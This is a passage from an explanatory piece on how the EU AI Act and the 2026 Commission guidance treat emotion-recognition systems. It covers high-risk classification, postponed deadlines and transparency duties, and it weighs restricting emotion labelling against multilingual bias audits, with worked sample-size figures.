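The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) list voice analysis of call-centre customers and smart watches that monitor mood as high-risk. Providers of high-risk systems will have to look for and correct biases that are likely to harm people's health or rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. This duty comes closest to requiring tests for skewed labels. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the start date for these systems from August 2026 to December 2027, mainly because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

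Systems already on the market by then will have to comply only if their design changes significantly, except that those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A voice analyser that over-predicts anger in one language could therefore legally stay in use for years without meeting the new duties.

Organisations that use emotion recognition must inform the people exposed to it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) confirm that this duty was not delayed. The law firm Stephenson Harwood points out that giving notice doesn't make a prohibited use lawful. Customers can also know that the software is running without knowing how often it misreads speakers of their language.

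Text analysis may still fall under other parts of the Act. Its separate high-risk rules for managing workers could cover software that scores employees by the emotions in their messages. Software for diagnosing depression might count as a medical device, and if it needs an outside assessment as one, high-risk duties will apply from August 2028. Under the draft guidelines, companion chatbots aren't specifically classed as high-risk but could be if they infer emotions from voice or video calls.

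For AI systems that aren't high-risk, the 2026 regulation permits companies to process sensitive data, such as health information, when this is strictly necessary to find and correct serious biases. It states that this permission creates no obligation to look for such biases. This provision therefore doesn't require a company that sells text-based opinion analysis to test its labels in every language.

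### Restriction or testing?

People who want to restrict emotion labelling can point to Recital 44 and to research by Barrett and others that questions whether facial movements reliably reveal emotions. If facial movements don't, a model can match every annotator and still be wrong about the person. Text has the same problem: Li and colleagues found that readers and models both agreed poorly with what writers said they felt. Testing also doesn't address unequal power, since an employee may be unable to refuse monitoring however accurate it is.

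The argument for testing instead of a broad ban is that a ban would also prevent useful applications. The Commission itself acknowledges benefits in safety and medical care. People who replaced the software would also make mistakes about other cultures. Xu and Hu recommend audits in several languages, cautious safeguards for high-risk uses and a way to refer users to qualified professionals.

Such audits are feasible for common emotions. If 5% of messages are angry, a random sample of 1,000 would contain about 50 angry ones, and Inoshita and colleagues advise caution below that number. With five annotators per message, an audit would take 5,000 judgements per language, or 120,000 for the EU's 24 official languages. For an emotion found in only 0.5% of messages, it would take ten times as many judgements.

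Testing is most convincing for opinion research, where analysts can use measured error rates to correct the totals. It offers less protection when a label leads to a decision about one person. In the alert example, the company could cut language B's alerts from 1,000 to 500 and bring its ratio down to 1, but some of the remaining alerts could still put warnings on calm customers' accounts.
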